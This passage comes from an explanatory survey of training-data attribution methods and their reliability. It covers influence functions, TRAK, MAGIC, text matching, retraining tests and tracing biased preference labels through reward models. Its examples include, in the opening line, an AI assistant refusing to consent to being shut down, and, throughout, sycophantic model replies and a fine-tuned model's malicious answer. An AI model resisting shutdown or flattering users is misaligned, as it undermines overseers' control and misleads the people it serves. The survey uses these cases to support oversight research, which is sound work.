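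One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one on Anglican bishops in colonial America and one on Israeli coalition politics. These two passages shared little with the reply except words like "continue" and "existing".

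DataInf is a faster, approximate method that suits smaller training runs. The exact calculation averages one matrix per record and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each record's matrix first and then averages the inverses. Each of these inverses has a simple formula, so only dot products between gradients remain to be computed. Changing the order introduces an error. For the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the inverse of the average is ½, but the average of the inverses is ⅔.

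In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used DataInf on reward models trained with LoRA, which cut the number of trained parameters to 42 million. Each gradient still took up 160 megabytes, so they compressed it to 256 kilobytes. This reduced gradient storage for a training set of 15,000 preference labels from 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes. Once the compressed gradients are ready, the scores take seconds to compute. An overseer interested only in preference labels could run this on fairly ordinary equipment.

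### Learning from retrained models

Another approach does use retraining, but each run gives information about many records at once. To build a datamodel, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and measure its behavior. They then fit a simple statistical model that predicts the behavior from which records the subset contains. A record's weight in this statistical model is its estimated effect. Because the estimates come from real retraining, they require no Hessian and no assumption about minima. Chang and colleagues count datamodels among the methods with the best results, but rule them out for pretraining a large language model, which is expensive to do even once.

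Retraining is more realistic for the later stages of training. If the overseer only wants to compare twelve versions of the instructions given to feedback workers, she can train the reward model twelve more times, leaving out the labels made under a different version each time. She doesn't need an influence formula when there are few groups and training the model takes little compute.

TRAK is designed to provide the benefits of a datamodel without the retraining. It treats the finished network as a simple regression whose inputs are compressed gradients, and uses the standard formulas for how a regression changes when a data point is removed. Its computing requirements are therefore similar to those of other methods based on compressed gradients. The approximation is accurate only to the extent that a large network behaves like a regression near its final parameters.

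### Following the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the entire training run as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for every record, so it doesn't need to assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss. It works backward through the training steps to compute exactly how a slight change in each weight would alter the final output. This requires the model's state at every step, and saving all of those states would take far too much memory. The underlying algorithm, REPLAY, therefore saves only some of them and rebuilds the others by rerunning short stretches of training (*GUILD*, 2026). An earlier method, SOURCE, approximates this kind of backward calculation.

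Training involves chance, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Most methods estimate how the average retrained model would behave. MAGIC instead holds the random choices fixed and estimates how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. An overseer needs this estimate for a model already in use. A payer may prefer the average, since it seems unfair to pay a novelist less because of where her book happened to fall in the training order. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's results over several runs would provide this, with several times as much computation.

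MAGIC predicts the effect of small random deletions almost perfectly, but it requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and standard procedures often need modification to meet this requirement. A developer can't always apply it to a model that has already finished training. MAGIC also computes a derivative, though an exact one, so for the four numbers above it would give −1.5, just as the influence function does.

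The biggest limit is that each query takes about as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the total computation by combining queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of them, so they choose a few combinations that carry the most information and estimate the individual results from those. So far they have tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

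The same fact helps anyone who needs only a total. An overseer can average a measure of flattery over a thousand test conversations and treat the average as a single query. A payer who divides revenue once a year could do something similar with a sample of that year's conversations. Paying contributors separately for each answer would require a separate result for every answer, which would take too much computation for any large model.

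### Matching text

Searching for similar text takes much less computation than the methods above. BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Users get results within seconds and can check them by reading.

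Neither BM25 nor OLMoTrace shows that a training document caused an output. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for any model that gave the same answer. OLMoTrace shows that a phrase was in the training data, but the model might have produced the phrase without training on the document that contains it.

Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, but training the model on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. In one case, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died. TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name. The biography wouldn't help a reader check the fact, but it's a plausible clue to how the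 model reached its answer.

Text matching is a sensible first step when the behavior consists of particular words, such as a copied paragraph or a false quotation.

### Choosing what to measure

Every influence formula contains f, a number somebody must choose to represent the behavior. f must change smoothly with the model's parameters. A count of flattering answers in 100 test conversations changes in jumps, for example from 60 to 61 when one answer flips. Between jumps its gradient is zero, so the formula gives every record zero influence. The overseer needs a smooth substitute for the count, and the choice of substitute affects which records rank as most influential.

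Influence is usually measured on the loss for one answer. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, and the model replies, "What a great observation! Yes, you can see it from the moon." The loss covers every word of this reply. Articles about the moon and the Great Wall make many of those words more likely, so they may score highly even if they have nothing to do with flattery.

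Measuring a contrast removes some of this. The overseer writes a second reply that corrects the user politely, then subtracts each record's influence on the correction from its influence on the flattery. Whatever the two replies share largely cancels out. Sindlinger and colleagues use this technique on pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For some grammatical patterns, scoring the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as the contrast, but for reflexive pronouns like these the rankings differed and the contrast was essential. The method depends on well-matched pairs. If the polite correction is also longer and more formal than the flattery, the scores will partly reflect length and formality.

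*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a measurement from inside the model as f. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these lists that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or malice. Here f is the strength of the activations in that direction, and the rest of the influence formula is unchanged.

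In one test, a model was fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and malicious opinions, then asked how to get revenge. Its violent reply also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions, based on the loss, traced the reply to groups of training records about legal terms, tax relief and dining. With the "evil" direction as f instead of the loss, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came mostly from the malicious half of the data. The second list is much more useful for removing the malice, provided the direction represents malice and not just grim subjects.

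The internal measure added almost no computing time. Scoring 1,000 records took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for the standard method, excluding the time to invert the Hessian in both cases. Kowal and colleagues also tried a 57-second shortcut that skips the gradients and checks only how strongly each record activates the direction when the model processes it. This is closer to text matching than to measuring influence, because it finds records that resemble the trait in the model's internal representation without estimating how training on them changed the model. The shortcut worked well when the harmful records looked like the behavior in question but sometimes failed when they did not, as with a set of faulty mathematics solutions that made a model more malicious.

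The choice of f, the quantity being measured, can matter more than how the Hessian is approximated. When Liu and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time, using the usual training loss as f reduced accuracy by 9.3%, and using a different Hessian approximation reduced it by 5.1%. Their experiments used images, so the figures may not carry over to language.

When pay depends on influence, choosing f also decides who gets paid. If f is the average loss on customers' conversations, records that make ordinary wording more predictable earn more. If f reflects whether customers were satisfied, a rare manual that helped solve a difficult problem might earn more. The mathematics works equally well for both, so the parties would have to negotiate which to use.

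### Fast methods that keep only the order

Attribution can cost far more than the output it explains. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that an accurate method took two hours to trace one generated image to a training set of 100,000 images, while image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. They speed up attribution through distillation, which trains a small, fast model to imitate a slow method. They ran the slow method on 5,000 generated images and taught the fast model to place each one near the training images that influenced it most. Attributing an image then requires only a search for its near neighbors, which takes a few seconds even for very large collections.

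Liu and colleagues do something similar with the image generator's own activations, and can attribute a picture in less time than it takes to generate. For language models, *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text model on influence rankings from a larger one, and processes records 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute.

These fast models learn to rank records by their effect, but not to estimate how large each effect is. Wang and colleagues converted the slow method's scores to ranks before training, and Liu and colleagues trained their model to put pairs of records in the right order. A ranking is enough for an overseer, who only needs a short list of records to test by retraining, but a payer needs to know the size of each effect. Suppose three contributors' true effects are 50, 30 and 20 in one case, and 98.5, 1 and 0.5 in another. The ranking is the same in both, but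 a fair division of $100 would give the second contributor $30 in the first case and $1 in the second.

Some slower methods also discard the size of each effect. TrackStar scales all gradients to one length, and when Liu and colleagues restored the original lengths in their own slow method, its rankings got worse. Scaling can therefore improve the search for influential records while making the scores less suitable for dividing money. MAGIC preserves the size of each effect, but each query would cost a payer about as much as the developer spent on training the model.

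## Checking influence scores against retrained models

An influence score predicts how a model's behavior would change if it were retrained without a given record. Researchers check these predictions by removing some records, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in behavior with the predicted one. They only need to test a sample of records to judge a scoring method.

In one common test, which Zhang and colleagues used on their substitute models, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they predict the retrained model's behavior by adding up the scores of the records left out. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the predicted ranking of the subsets matches the ranking by actual behavior.

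Another test compares models retrained without the highest-scoring records to models retrained without an equal number of random ones. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 57% when they chose the 2,000 at random, 43% when they chose them by comparing gradients, and 38% when they used influence functions with EK-FAC. Each figure is an average over five retrained models. The gaps were smaller on a set of multiple-choice questions (81%, 79% and 74%, in the same order).

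The records with the highest scores therefore mattered. But a method could pass this test by putting the right 2,000 records at the top, even if it got their order and the sizes of their scores wrong. Someone paying contributors needs to know the size of each record's effect, and this test doesn't show whether any single record's score is right.

### Why a single network is a poor reference

Influence functions predict the effects of retraining well for simple statistical models, but Bae, Ng and colleagues found otherwise for neural networks in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They retrained handwritten-digit classifiers from scratch, leaving out one training example each time. Across five network designs, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is almost no relationship.

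They traced the mismatch to five sources. A network has many equally good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one, whereas the formula describes a small movement away from the finished model. Damping, the constant that makes the Hessian invertible, also keeps the estimate close to the current parameters. And because developers stop training early, part of the change from further training has nothing to do with the missing record. These three accounted for most of the mismatch. The other two are errors in the calculation itself, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and inverting the Hessian only approximately. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller.

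So the usual fixes leave a formula that answers a different question fairly accurately. In the notation used earlier, with ε = −1/n for removal, the question is which parameters θ minimize

(1/n) Σ D(θ, θ*; zᵢ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

D measures how much the new model's prediction for a record differs from the finished model's, and is zero when they agree. The last term is the damping. The solution is the small adjustment to the finished model described earlier, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Its rank correlations with influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.99 in the same five networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) argues that, with these fixes, the formula gives the exact influence on this other quantity and should not count as an approximation of the original one.

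Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence scores, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require knowing how the model would turn out if retrained without the data. An overseer's search for suspicious preference labels is similar. The scores are harder to defend in a contract. If a developer promises to pay authors for what the model would have lacked without their books, a score that describes a small adjustment to the finished model measures something else. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends choosing what to measure before judging how well a method approximates it.

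### Random seeds

Even the original quantity has no single value, because training is partly random. Each run uses a different seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so each run produces a different model.

Suppose again that a model flatters users in 60 of 100 test conversations, and in 57 after retraining without one worker's labels. If models trained on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so a drop of 3 could easily be chance. To reduce that standard deviation to 1 point, the developer would have to average 32 runs with the labels and 32 without. A single record might have an effect closer to a hundredth of that size, which would take 10,000 times as many runs to measure with the same relative precision.

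Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that much of the poor agreement with retraining comes from this noise between training runs. They redefine the target as the change in the distribution of models that training could produce. In small experiments, common attribution methods predicted that change well, even though comparisons between single runs showed poor agreement. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how training converges, differentiating through a long enough training run gives nearly the same result as an influence function. The correlation between the two reached 90% in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete.

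This makes influence functions more credible as estimates of an average, but it doesn't make a single score from one model reliable. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all varied considerably when the researchers changed only the order of the training data. In one illustration, a record scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

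An average over retrained models can also miss a real contribution. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply. A payer who looked only at average performance would give that point's contributor very little.

### A test with a known answer

In a retraining test, researchers usually remove the records with the highest influence scores and check whether the retrained model behaves differently. Sindlinger and colleagues instead chose something for a model to learn, arranged the data so that they knew which sentences taught it, and then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

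The researchers trained GPT-2-type models, which are older and much smaller than current chatbots, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any sentence that had the property. They counted a test question only if the full model got it right and the filtered model got it wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences made the difference. They then ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on the answer, using the contrast between a right and a wrong answer described earlier, and looked at the top ten.

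The filtering generally worked for grammar. The largest model chose correctly in 86% of test pairs involving words like "anymore", which normally need a negation nearby, but in 54% when trained without the sentences that contained the pattern. Guessing would give 50%. Filtering worked much less well for facts. Removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, often left the model's answer unchanged, probably because the answer could be inferred from related facts. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well enough to learn, only 261 met the condition for a fair test.

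The best influence methods produced these results, compared here with plain text search by BM25:

| Property of the removed sentences | Share of the top ten with the property | Text search |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
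| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on the public-domain and openly licensed Common Corpus | At most 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | At most 26% | Lower |

Text search (BM25) won easily on reflexives because a single word identifies them. It also did better on facts than the table suggests, because contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the word "Paris" and leaves only the country names to search for. When the researchers searched for the correct sentence alone, it improved substantially.

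Even 26% is far better than chance, since only a tiny fraction of the 5 million sentences mention both halves of any one fact. It would still be a poor basis for payment. If a payer divided a fee among the people who wrote the ten top-ranked Wikipedia sentences, seven or more of the ten payments would typically go to people whose sentences didn't link the two halves of the fact.

Many of the other sentences had some connection to the answer. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn that a boy hurts "himself". For facts, the K-FAC method on the Wikipedia models returned sentences with only one of the two names 66% of the time and both names 19%. About 22% of the results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight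 in a very short text. A payment scheme with this flaw would overpay people who wrote very short texts such as datelines.

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and comparing gradients without a curvature correction was consistently worst. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions can point to the wrong data, which could lead to unfair compensation, undeserved blame or the removal of harmless records. They used one random seed and small models, so a repeat of the study could give different percentages, but their warning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

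### When the cause doesn't look like the effect

The top-ten test counts a sentence as a miss if it lacks the property, even if the sentence helped the model learn. Only retraining can distinguish a surprising cause from a scoring mistake. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 extra models to do this for 15 grammatical patterns.

Their models had 67 million parameters and were trained on 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia. For each pattern, the researchers ranked the sentences by influence, discarded those that contained the pattern, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained without these sentences, and separately without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as the original and saw the remaining data in the same order, which removed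 much of the noise from random seeds. The researchers tested the models on different sentences from those used to compute the scores.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern and in all five versions of the model. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. Removing one pattern's sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on other patterns.

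One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The pattern involved reflexives after a longer kind of subject, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves," so a reader looking for that construction would have rejected the ESPN sentence. This is good evidence that influence functions can find causes that text search misses, and it makes the low percentages in Sindlinger and colleagues' study look less damning.

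The evidence concerns groups of 60,000 sentences, though. Dai and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show that scores predict the size of an effect. The largest losses also tended to occur on patterns the models had barely learned, where a small effect may be enough to change the answer. Training the models for this check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, compared with 190 to compute influence.

### Tracing facts in larger models

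Repeating that experiment with a model a hundred times the size would be expensive, so studies of larger models use weaker checks. Chang and colleagues call retraining intractable for their 8-billion-parameter model. Instead, they train the finished model for one more step on a single passage that TrackStar ranked highly, then measure how much more probable the answer becomes.

The earlier comparison of TrackStar with BM25 is based on this test. TrackStar's top ten passages raised the probability by 2.11% on average, and BM25's raised it by 0.83%. However, BM25's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact affected the model less than the ones TrackStar chose.

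The one-step test favors methods like TrackStar over BM25, because comparing gradients is almost the same as predicting what one training step will do. The test also measures what a passage adds to a fully trained model. For a well-known fact, this can differ greatly from the leave-one-out effect, which is what the model would lack if it had never trained on the passage. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn common facts early, after which the passages they learned from produce only small gradients. An irrelevant text may then rank first. For the statement that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage was an announcement for a comics podcast.

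They also found that small tests can overstate how well a method works. When they tested TRAK as earlier researchers had, with 300 wrong candidate passages for each question, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a passage stating the fact always comes first. The score fell to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates, which is the scale a payment system would have to handle.

Ruis and colleagues examined two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was tested on more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

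For questions about the slope of a line, the top-scoring documents often explained the formula or implemented it in code, with different numbers from those in the question. The same document tended to help with many questions of the same type. If the scores are right, people who explained the method deserve part of the credit for solving a problem they never saw. Ruis and colleagues had no retrained versions of these pretrained models to confirm the scores, and their retraining tests all involved fine-tuning.

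### Influence spread over many records

Grosse and colleagues had already found in 2023 that influence is spread across many passages. In their models, the scores roughly followed a power law. A few passages scored much higher than the rest, but no small group of them could account for an answer. For example, their 52-billion-parameter model completed "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", and one of the passages they show as influential had a score of 0.055. If that score is accurate, another copy of the passage would raise the probability of the answer by about 6% of its existing value.

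Influence also dropped to almost nothing when the key phrases came in the opposite order. By that pattern, a textbook that introduces the Consumer Price Index and then says it measures inflation would earn little credit for this completion, while one that mentions inflation first could earn more. Without retraining, it is hard to tell whether this reflects how the model learned or a weakness of the method.

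Spread-out influence is a problem for a payer because the highest scores, which researchers check most, may make up only a small part of the total. Most of the payments would then depend on millions of tiny scores that nobody has checked.

### Why scores don't simply add up

People usually contribute more than one record, so a payer would want to add up each person's scores. The sum is valid only if the records' effects are independent, which they aren't when the model learns the same thing from several records.

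Suppose the training data contains ten copies of a poem, and each gives the model an independent 50% chance of learning it. With all ten, the model learns the poem with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Removing one copy lowers this by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the ten individual effects add up to about 1 point. But removing all ten copies would lower the probability from 99.9% to zero. If one poet had posted all ten, crediting her with the sum would understate her real effect by a factor of about 100.

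The sum of individual records' scores can also be too high. If a model can solve a puzzle only after seeing both a rule and an example, it can no longer solve it when either one is removed. Each record then gets full credit, so the total is twice their combined effect.

Influence functions also have a problem with groups, because they assume that a model's response to removing data is linear. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this assumption rose sharply as they removed a larger percentage of the training examples. Retraining from scratch also became more likely to end at a different solution. Researchers are working on estimates for whole groups, but *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still tests its estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of a model retrained without the group.

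Adding up scores across many records reduces random error relative to the total. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the total error grows only about a hundredfold while the total influence grows ten-thousandfold. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel, so if scores for datelines are too high, a contributor with 10,000 datelines would be overpaid for each one.

It is better to remove all of a person's records together and retrain. A poet who had posted ten copies of her poem would then get full credit for them. This wouldn't help ten different people who had each posted one copy, because removing any one copy would hardly change the model. Retraining without all ten can establish that together they taught the model the poem, but how to divide the credit among the ten people is a separate decision.

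### How far the tests reach

None of the studies described here checked influence scores by retraining a large model. Grosse and colleagues computed influence for a model with 52 billion parameters and checked their approximations against the proximal Bregman response. They left open how well that quantity captures training, and expected it to miss abrupt changes, such as a model reorganizing how it represents information. Chang and colleagues searched an entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens and checked their results with the one-step test. The experiments that retrained language models from scratch used at most 5.6 billion tokens. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra covers more than 10 trillion, well over a thousand times as many.

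Tests on small models may be informative about large ones, since Dai and colleagues cite research in which changes to training data affected small and large models in correlated ways. But the passages that Grosse and colleagues found influential changed with model size, so the same contributor could rank high for one model and low for another.

Commercial models also go through several stages of training. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. scored only the pretraining data, even where fine-tuning had shaped the answers they examined. Such a score can't divide responsibility between an author whose page was in the pretraining data and a feedback worker who labeled answers later. Retraining costs less for narrower products, such as a model trained on one music catalog, and for reward models, whose training sets are small.

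### What to ask of an attribution claim

Someone who sees a claim that certain people's data caused a behavior, or earned a share of revenue, can ask for the following:

- The exact quantity that the score estimates. "Influence" may mean the effect of retraining from scratch, of adjusting the finished model, or of one more training step.
- A retraining test on the model in question, or on one close to it in size, data and stage of training. The test questions should be different from those used to compute the scores.
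- Results for equally large groups of records chosen at random and by text search. A fall in accuracy means little if removing any 60,000 sentences would have caused it.
- The variation between models trained on identical data with different seeds, which the claimed effect should clearly exceed.
- A test of the unit that the claim is about. If the claim concerns a person, the test should remove all of that person's records together.
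- The number of records searched. A top ten drawn from a sample may leave out the real causes.
- For payments, a comparison of predicted and actual effects in size as well as order, including contributors near the bottom of the ranking.

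## Tracing a behavior through preference labels and the reward model

A preference label affects a chatbot only indirectly, by shaping the reward model's scores, which are then used to train the language model. Influence functions can estimate a label's effect on the reward model, but tracing that effect to a particular chatbot reply is much harder.

### What one label does to the reward model

Suppose the record holds the two replies about seeing the Great Wall from the moon, and the feedback worker marked the flattering one over the polite correction. Call the chosen answer a and the other one b. A reward model gives each answer to the prompt x a score, written r(x, a) and r(x, b). Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

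P(the worker chooses a) = σ(d), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b) and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If a is two points ahead, it is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every answer would change nothing. Training minimizes the loss

ℓ = −log σ(d)

which is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice the worker made. The gradient of this loss is

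∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(d)) · (∇r(x, a) − ∇r(x, b))

The second bracket is the direction in which the parameters must move to widen the gap. The factor in front is one minus the probability the reward model gives the label, and it determines how strongly the label moves the parameters. The factor is about 0.12 if the reward model scores the worker's choice two points above the alternative, and about 0.88 if it scores the choice two points below. The estimated effect of removing a label is proportional to the same factor, so labels that contradict the reward model tend to get large scores.

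One worker may contradict the reward model because she knew that the Great Wall isn't visible from the moon and her colleagues didn't, and another because he clicked without reading. The formula gives both labels the same factor, 0.88.

A bias that most workers share causes the opposite problem. If nearly everyone rewards flattery, the reward model learns to predict it, and each flattering label ends up with a factor near 0.12. The labels from the few workers who preferred the correction then have the largest gradients. An overseer who looked only at the size of the scores would question those workers first, even though they didn't share the bias.

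Correcting a label also has a different effect from deleting it. Deleting the label changes the multiplier on the second bracket from −(1 − σ(d)) to 0, which is a small change if the reward model already predicts the label. Flipping the label changes the multiplier to +σ(d), a difference of exactly 1 whatever the gap was, so flipping a label the model already predicts changes the multiplier as much as flipping a surprising one.

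### Searching for biased labels

The overseer needs a standard for judging whether a label is harmful. Min and colleagues use a validation set, a separate group of comparisons whose labels the overseer trusts. A training label gets a high score if giving it more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the validation labels.

They tested this by planting bad labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as better. In another they flipped 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic answer, as rated by two language models. The validation set for the first experiment held 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and the set for the second held 171 pairs in which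 it was less sycophantic.

The standard measure of such a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy, while simpler statistical detectors reached about 0.6. Influence scores also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

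Even with an AUC of 0.711, an overseer would have many labels to check, because flipped labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels the researchers flipped for sycophancy, she would also have to flag 51% of the others. She would then have about 7,800 labels to read, including about 500 flipped ones. For length bias, she would have about 5,500 to read, including roughly 790 flipped ones.

The labels at the top of the ranking are more useful. In a second test, Min and colleagues scored the original labels, with none flipped. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 labels with the highest scores for length bias and 100 random ones, without knowing which answer the original worker had chosen. They considered 47 of the top 100 wrong, against 13 of the random 100. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. One of the top 100 concerned a user who was locked out of a car and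 asked whom to call. The original worker had chosen a long answer about a jump-start app over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

"Wrong" here means the paper's judges disagreed with the original worker. They agreed with 38 of the top 100 labels for length bias and called another 15 ties, so a high score is only a reason to recheck a label.

### The choice of validation set

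The results depend heavily on the validation set, so an overseer can't simply reuse trusted comparisons from another project. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set with pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and answers from a newer model, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620.

In another test, the better answer in the validation set was always the longer one. The AUC fell to 0.202, far below chance, because the ranking had nearly reversed. The method now rated labels that favored short answers as harmful and the planted errors as helpful. Whoever picks the validation set therefore decides which labels count as biased. A small set is enough, because performance leveled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

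Retraining confirmed that the high-scoring labels affected the reward model. After Min and colleagues flipped the 9.84% of labels with the highest scores for length bias, the new reward model chose correctly on 64.1% of the short-answer pairs, up from 49.9%, but its accuracy on the long-answer pairs fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both kinds of pair, accuracy rose only from about 47% to 49%, so the reward model did no better than chance before or after the flipping. The length experiment traced a bias through a reward model that had learned little about helpfulness. The sycophancy experiment is more encouraging, because flipping high-scoring labels raised accuracy across both kinds of pair from about 64% to 70%.

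### A simulated expert and a simulated novice

Min and colleagues also asked whether influence scores could teach a less skilled worker to judge as an expert does. They simulated both the expert, Alice, and the less skilled worker, Bob, with formulas that chose between answers using a weighted sum of ratings. The ratings came from real people, who had scored each answer in HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights penalized verbosity, while every version of Bob's weights rewarded it.

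The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels for 8,218 pairs and used Alice's labels for 432 pairs as the validation set. They then divided Bob's labels into the half that helped the reward model predict Alice's choices and the half that made its predictions worse, and calculated new weights for Bob that best separated the two. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%. Two methods based only on detecting unusual records lowered his agreement with her.

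No real worker learned anything or was traced in this experiment. Alice and Bob saw identical ratings for every answer and differed only in how they weighted them, whereas a real novice might misjudge whether an answer is correct. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that real workers are unlikely to revise their approach by studying thousands of scores. In the other experiments, the researchers used a rule to plant errors throughout the dataset, so those errors didn't come from a single worker either.

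A developer with good provenance records could trace an actual worker's influence by retraining the reward model without that person's labels. Min and colleagues trained each of their reward models on a single graphics card, so retraining is realistic for models of that size, at least when only a few workers are under investigation.

### What breaks after the reward model

In the next stage, the developer adjusts the language model to maximize the average of

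r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes the answer y to the prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage began. The second term penalizes drift from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The worker's label helped shape r but does not appear in this expression. The training records at this stage are prompts, answers the language model wrote, and the scores of those answers.

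An influence function assumes a fixed dataset, but here the dataset changes during training. Suppose record 48,113 slightly raises the reward for compliments. After one round of training, the model gives compliments a little more often. The next round's records therefore contain more compliments, which earn the higher reward again. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, warn that if a method ignores this loop, its errors could grow exponentially from round to round. They can't simply differentiate through the loop, because the model picks its words partly at random.

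If training reached the exact maximum of its objective, the final probability of each answer would be proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, scoring the flattering answer 0.1 points higher than the correction would multiply its odds against the correction by about 2.7, so a model that had chosen it over the correction 20% of the time would choose it about 40% of the time. This formula gives some idea of the amplification but can't replace a trace, because real training stops short of the maximum and samples only some of the possible answers.

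Hu and colleagues avoid the loop by treating each round separately. The records are fixed within a round, so they can score each one by comparing gradients, much as TracIn does. For a chatbot, a record is a prompt and the model's answer. It scores well if training on it pushes the model toward answers that earned more reward than expected. They tested the method while using reinforcement learning to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic. Before each update, they discarded the records with negative scores, about half of the total. Training then needed fewer than half as many rounds to beat the standard method and took about a quarter of the time.

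This is useful to a developer, but the scores are for answers that no contributor wrote. They also cover only one round at a time, and Hu and colleagues concede that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so an overseer can't use them to determine how the finished model would have behaved without a given record.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, take a different shortcut. They collect the language model's answers to test questions before and after reinforcement learning, then estimate how much each preference label contributed to the difference between the reward model's scores for the two sets of answers. This identifies labels that made the reward model favor the change in behavior, but it doesn't measure how much of the change the reward caused. Li and colleagues checked their estimates mainly by seeing whether they matched intuition, without retraining.

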